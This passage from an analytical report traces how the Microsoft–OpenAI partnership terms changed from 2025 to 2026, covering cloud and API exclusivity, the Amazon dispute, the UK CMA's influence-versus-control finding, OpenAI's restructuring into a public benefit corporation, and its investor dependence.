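OpenAI lost potential sales to companies like the insurer. The CMA found that Microsoft's control of compute had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. The January 2025 revision did little to change this, because OpenAI could not run the API on computing from its new suppliers.

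In October 2025 the companies kept API exclusivity until AGI but allowed US government national security customers to get the API on any cloud. API products that OpenAI developed with another company had to run on Azure, while other products could run anywhere. The agreement gave OpenAI more freedom, but it also made it commercially important whether each new product counted as an API product.

### The dispute over Amazon

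On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. BTW Media's *Microsoft weighs legal challenge over Amazon OpenAI cloud deal* explains that the sum was an investment, with $15 billion at first and $35 billion more if OpenAI met certain conditions, although several headlines called it a cloud deal. Microsoft objected to a related agreement that made AWS the exclusive third-party cloud provider for Frontier, OpenAI's platform where companies build and run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps).

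Frontier was hard to classify under the October terms. It was a platform with many functions, which sounds like a non-API product. But its agents would depend on OpenAI's models, and a company building its own agents is doing much the same thing as a developer who uses the API. TechSpot reported that the dispute centred on a system called the Stateful Runtime Environment. A "stateful" system keeps track of earlier steps, while a stateless one treats each request separately. OpenAI could argue that this memory made the service different from an API, and Microsoft could answer that customers would still be reaching OpenAI's models through Amazon.

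On 18 March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). Microsoft's position was that all access to OpenAI's models had to go through Azure, according to Techzine's *Microsoft is considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon*. "We know our contract," a person familiar with Microsoft's thinking told the Financial Times. That position is broader than the published October terms, which let OpenAI serve non-API products on any cloud. The unpublished contract may have supported Microsoft, but Microsoft and OpenAI settled before any court could examine it.

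OpenAI's plan to sell through AWS was the immediate reason for the new negotiations, The Decoder reported, citing The Information. Altman and Nadella reportedly worked out the changes over a few weeks. The companies' April agreement let OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud, so the classification of Frontier no longer mattered. Cafetechinenglish's *An amicable split between OpenAI and Microsoft* reports that OpenAI announced a day later that it would distribute its models through AWS. The insurer in the earlier example would no longer need a separate account with OpenAI or Microsoft.

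According to Bloomberg Law, Microsoft's revenue-share payments ended in exchange for this freedom. Microsoft also kept a smaller advantage for Azure, where OpenAI's products would "ship first". The announcement set no minimum interval before a product could appear elsewhere, so the advantage might last hours or months.

The exception to this rule is also oddly worded. It applies if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what a product needs, which, read literally, would not cover a product that Microsoft could support but did not want to. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, replaced "and" with "or", which makes more commercial sense and would let OpenAI go elsewhere whether Microsoft was unable or unwilling to support the product. The article appeared on 28 July and said the partnership had changed "again", but it describes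 the April terms and does not appear to report a further amendment.

| Right | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP licence | Exclusive except for OpenAI's own identical rights; through 2030; excludes some AGI-related IP | Exclusive until the panel verifies AGI; models and products through 2032, including those after AGI; research methods until AGI or through 2030 | Non-exclusive; models and products through 2032; no announcement about research methods |
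| Revenue share: OpenAI's payments | Reportedly 20%, through 2030 | Continue until the panel verifies AGI, over a longer period | Same percentage through 2030, regardless of AGI; cap reportedly $38 billion |
| Revenue share: Microsoft's payments | Reportedly 20% of Azure sales of OpenAI's models, plus a share of Bing revenue | No separate change announced | Ended |
| API exclusivity | API runs only on Azure | Continues until AGI, except for US national security customers; non-API products may run on any cloud | Ended; products ship first on Azure, with an exception |

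## What the terms meant for OpenAI's independence and restructuring

How much independence OpenAI gained in January 2025 depends on how much power Microsoft had over it before. The CMA investigated that question for fifteen months, using UK merger law's distinction between influencing a company and controlling it.

### Influence and control

A company has material influence over another if it can affect the other's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. It has de facto control if it can determine that policy without holding a majority of the votes. "Policy" here means how a business behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial aims. Microsoft would have material influence if it could stop OpenAI from working with a rival software company, and de facto control if it could choose OpenAI's partners. The law sets no clear boundary between the two, so the CMA looks at how the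 relationship works in practice as well as at the contracts.

A move from material influence to de facto control can count as a merger. Microsoft acknowledged to the CMA that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The admission carried little risk because the CMA's deadline for reviewing that influence had passed. The CMA could have jurisdiction only if Microsoft had later gained de facto control.

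OpenAI's account of Microsoft's influence changed during the CMA's inquiry. In December 2023 and May 2024, it told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control. In September 2024, it described Microsoft's position regarding five "critical inputs", which the CMA redacted. By then OpenAI wanted concessions from Microsoft, so it had a reason to make Microsoft look powerful to a regulator. The CMA also read both companies' internal documents, which makes its findings more reliable than either company's submissions.

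### Altman's dismissal and return

The CMA opened the inquiry because of events at OpenAI in November 2023. On 17 November the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to run a new research lab. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The next morning Microsoft publicly confirmed that it would hire any of them, and that evening OpenAI announced Altman's return and a largely new board.

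The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced the events surrounding Altman's dismissal and return but had not driven them. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for reasons unconnected with the partnership and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Microsoft then had little direct contact with the directors, and Altman consulted it about the new board without giving it a decisive say. However, the CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support.

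This reading is persuasive about control, since a company that could determine OpenAI's policy would be unlikely to have learned of the dismissal so late. But it may understate Microsoft's influence. Although the staff organised their own petition, their threat to leave was much more credible because Microsoft had jobs waiting for them.

### The evidence on governance, compute and technology

Microsoft had few formal powers over OpenAI's management. It gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. By January 2025 the board had grown from four members to ten, and Altman was the only executive on it. In October 2024 OpenAI had also raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks. The CMA thought this funding made OpenAI less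 financially dependent on Microsoft. But it also found that Microsoft had sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy.

The CMA found that Microsoft's control of compute supply let it put significant pressure on OpenAI. It accepted that the January revision reduced OpenAI's overall reliance on Microsoft and might weaken that pressure, but concluded that Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

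The evidence on technology was also mixed. Microsoft's consent rights had affected some of OpenAI's proposed partnerships, and the companies' early submissions about those rights apparently did not match their internal documents. But Microsoft pointed out that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023 to compete for Microsoft's business customers, and in 2024 had added ChatGPT features for Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive. Microsoft chose these examples to help its case, but they do show OpenAI acting against Microsoft's interests.

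### What the CMA decided

In March 2025 the CMA found that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control. It gave particular weight to OpenAI's recently reduced reliance on Microsoft for compute. The January revision therefore helped Microsoft's case, although the CMA did not say whether it would have decided differently without the revision.

The CMA decided that it had no jurisdiction to review the partnership as a merger because Microsoft had not moved from influence over OpenAI to control of it. It did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition, and it said its finding did not mean there were no competition concerns. According to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day, after a long preliminary investigation.

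### How far the revision freed OpenAI

Once OpenAI could take unmet demand to other suppliers, Microsoft could no longer hold back its research simply by building data centres too slowly.

But Microsoft kept most of its other means of influence, and OpenAI's new Azure commitment could tie it to Microsoft even without exclusivity.

In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that spending commitments, combined with investment and exclusivity, could turn AI developers into long-term customers of their cloud partners.

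A fixed commitment to Azure would restrict OpenAI's existing spending more than its growth, because OpenAI expected its annual computing costs to grow about sevenfold between 2024 and 2029. Suppose OpenAI has promised to spend $10 billion a year on Azure and needs that much compute. If Oracle offered to do $2 billion of that work for $1.6 billion, OpenAI would still owe Microsoft the full $10 billion, so accepting the offer would raise its total bill to $11.6 billion. If OpenAI needed $15 billion of compute, however, it could seek cheaper offers for the other $5 billion.

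Moving existing work is also slow. FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the company was still moving to Azure in December 2020, 17 months after agreeing to do so.

The FTC published the study on 17 January 2025, four days before Microsoft announced the new terms. The companies' own evidence ended in September 2024, so the staff treated Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The new terms made the staff's point about exclusivity partly out of date and their point about spending commitments more relevant.

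In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the study but objected to its section on possible consequences, which includes the discussion of switching costs. Joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, he argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and told readers to skip the section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". The staff also said that assessing the effects on competition was beyond the scope of their study. Ferguson's objection is a good reason not to infer harm to the whole market, but it has less force against the narrower point that a customer who must pay for Azure anyway has less reason to leave.

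The revision gave OpenAI real freedom to expand its computing but much less in how it sold its technology. Microsoft also kept a say in OpenAI's ownership, which became important when OpenAI tried to change its structure.

### The restructuring plan and the attorneys general

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation (PBC) to run its business. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI (2024) argued that investors would support the company at the scale it needed only if they received conventional shares. The plan would have made the nonprofit rich but ended its control of the company.

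Two state attorneys general could challenge this plan. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of such nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She had begun a review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI has its headquarters in California, where Attorney General Rob Bonta supervises charitable assets.

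On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. It mentioned Microsoft only as one of the parties with which it still had to work out the details. The January terms therefore seem to have had little influence on this decision, which was the most important change to the plan.

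### SoftBank's deadline

OpenAI also had a deadline for restructuring. In March 2025 SoftBank committed up to $40 billion, starting with $10 billion. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set the second payment at up to $30 billion if OpenAI recapitalised by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in some circumstances. If OpenAI missed the deadline, the second payment would be $10 billion, a potential loss of $20 billion.

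The condition concerned OpenAI's "economic waterfall", the rules for dividing profits among the investors and the nonprofit. It did not require the nonprofit to give up control, which helps explain why SoftBank could accept the May decision. The Decoder (2025), citing The Information, reported that Altman said SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment.

### Why Microsoft had to agree

There was no obvious formula for converting Microsoft's stake in OpenAI into ordinary shares, because their relative value depended on how profitable OpenAI would become. Microsoft owned a claim on profits up to a cap, which the FTC staff, citing press reports, put at $92 billion, while ordinary shares have no cap. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion in profits, a 27% shareholder would receive $270 billion, nearly three times the reported cap. A larger stake for Microsoft would also leave less for the nonprofit,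 the employees and the other investors.

Microsoft had a contractual right that strengthened its bargaining position. The CMA redacted the right's name but described it as a type of financial investor protection. In a footnote, the CMA records OpenAI's complaint that Microsoft had an incentive to use this right as leverage over the restructuring and so increase its influence over OpenAI. The CMA said the way Microsoft "may have used this right" was consistent with a high degree of influence, but it did not establish exactly what Microsoft had done.

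OpenAI complained about Microsoft's power over the restructuring in its submission to the CMA of 17 October 2024, which also described the new compute terms, a concession by Microsoft. Nothing published suggests that the concession removed that power. In March 2025 the CMA was still uncertain how large a stake Microsoft would have in the PBC and what rights would come with it.

The January terms did indirectly help OpenAI attract money from an investor other than Microsoft. The compute concession allowed Stargate to go ahead, and SoftBank Group cited Stargate when it explained its new investment in OpenAI. But SoftBank's deadline also gave Microsoft more leverage, since a delay could now cost OpenAI billions. Microsoft still had reason not to push too hard, because it owned a large part of OpenAI and would suffer if the company ran short of money.

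The January revision therefore solved OpenAI's urgent shortage of compute but mostly postponed the bargaining over the restructuring, including how ownership would be divided.

### From the memorandum to the recapitalisation

The companies took until 11 September 2025 to announce a preliminary agreement. Storyboard18's *Microsoft and OpenAI strike tentative deal to revise partnership terms* (2025) described weeks of tension over governance and shareholdings, and called Microsoft's approval essential. In their joint statement (OpenAI, 2025), the companies disclosed only that they had signed a non-binding memorandum and were still working on a final contract.

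The same day, Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, said in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would control the PBC and own a stake worth more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025). He said the memorandum with Microsoft outlined both the control and the stake. The negotiations with Microsoft therefore covered the nonprofit's place in the new company as well as Microsoft's.

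On 27 October OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), and the next day Delaware announced that it would not object to the restructuring. Both states secured the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model. If it halted a model that Microsoft wanted to sell, the directors could not weigh Microsoft's lost sales against the committee's concerns.

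California also requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control of the PBC or a change in its mission. These conditions make it harder for an investor to take over OpenAI by agreement with its board.

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October, the day it announced the new Microsoft agreement. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership at closing:

| Owner | Share of the PBC | Approximate value |
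|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Roughly 27% | $135 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years | $130 billion |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion, at the same valuation |

OpenAI also put Microsoft's stake at 32.5% before the effect of recent funding rounds. The stake could fall from 32.5% to 27% without Microsoft selling any shares. If Microsoft held 32.5 of 100 shares and OpenAI issued about 20 more to new investors, it would own 32.5 of about 120, or 27%. Both percentages are "as-converted", meaning that they count investments that could turn into shares as though they already had.

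Microsoft's stake was worth nearly ten times the $13.75 billion that FTC staff reported it had invested, and already more than the reported cap on its profits. But Microsoft gained no power to appoint directors, even though it owned slightly more of the company than the foundation did.

The foundation's independence from the company is less clear. At closing, all but one of its directors also sat on the PBC's board. California required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the foundation's board. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinised the restructuring, noted that the original plan had given the separate nonprofit no explicit role in AI safety. Compared with that plan, the attorneys general secured a substantial change, but its value depends on whether directors are willing to use their powers against a business they also help govern.

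### Dependence after the recapitalisation

The new structure brought in the money OpenAI had been waiting for. SoftBank paid a further $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, which raised its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion. It expected this to bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

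SoftBank arranged a $40 billion loan facility, mainly to fund its investment in OpenAI, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group to Get 40 B. Dlrs for Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reported that five Japanese and American banks were lending the money unsecured, with repayment due by March 2027. OpenAI was relying less on Microsoft's money but more on an investor that relied on short-term debt. That risk later eased. SoftBank drew $30 billion and decided to repay the remaining $25.9 billion early, in September 2026, according to SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026).

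Microsoft remained a huge supplier to OpenAI. Its revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 was $24.1 billion, about as much as OpenAI earned from all its own customers. OpenAI's reported revenue was about $8.8 billion in the second half of 2025, and meeting half of its 2026 target in the first half of that year would add $15 billion. Without investors' money, OpenAI would therefore have had little or nothing left for salaries and other suppliers after paying Microsoft.

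Microsoft had also come to depend on OpenAI for about a tenth of its revenue. If OpenAI cut its spending sharply, Microsoft would lose sales as well as value on its shares. This gave OpenAI some bargaining power, although Microsoft could sell at least some of the unused computing capacity to other customers.

OpenAI has also made large commitments to newer suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reach an understanding over ongoing contract negotiations* put its planned purchases from Oracle at $300 billion. Amazon has become an investor and a supplier, as Microsoft did in 2019, and some of the money it invests may return to it as payment for computing, a pattern FTC staff called "circular spending". With several large suppliers, OpenAI is less exposed to any one of them limiting its growth as easily as Microsoft once could, but it must keep raising money to pay them all.
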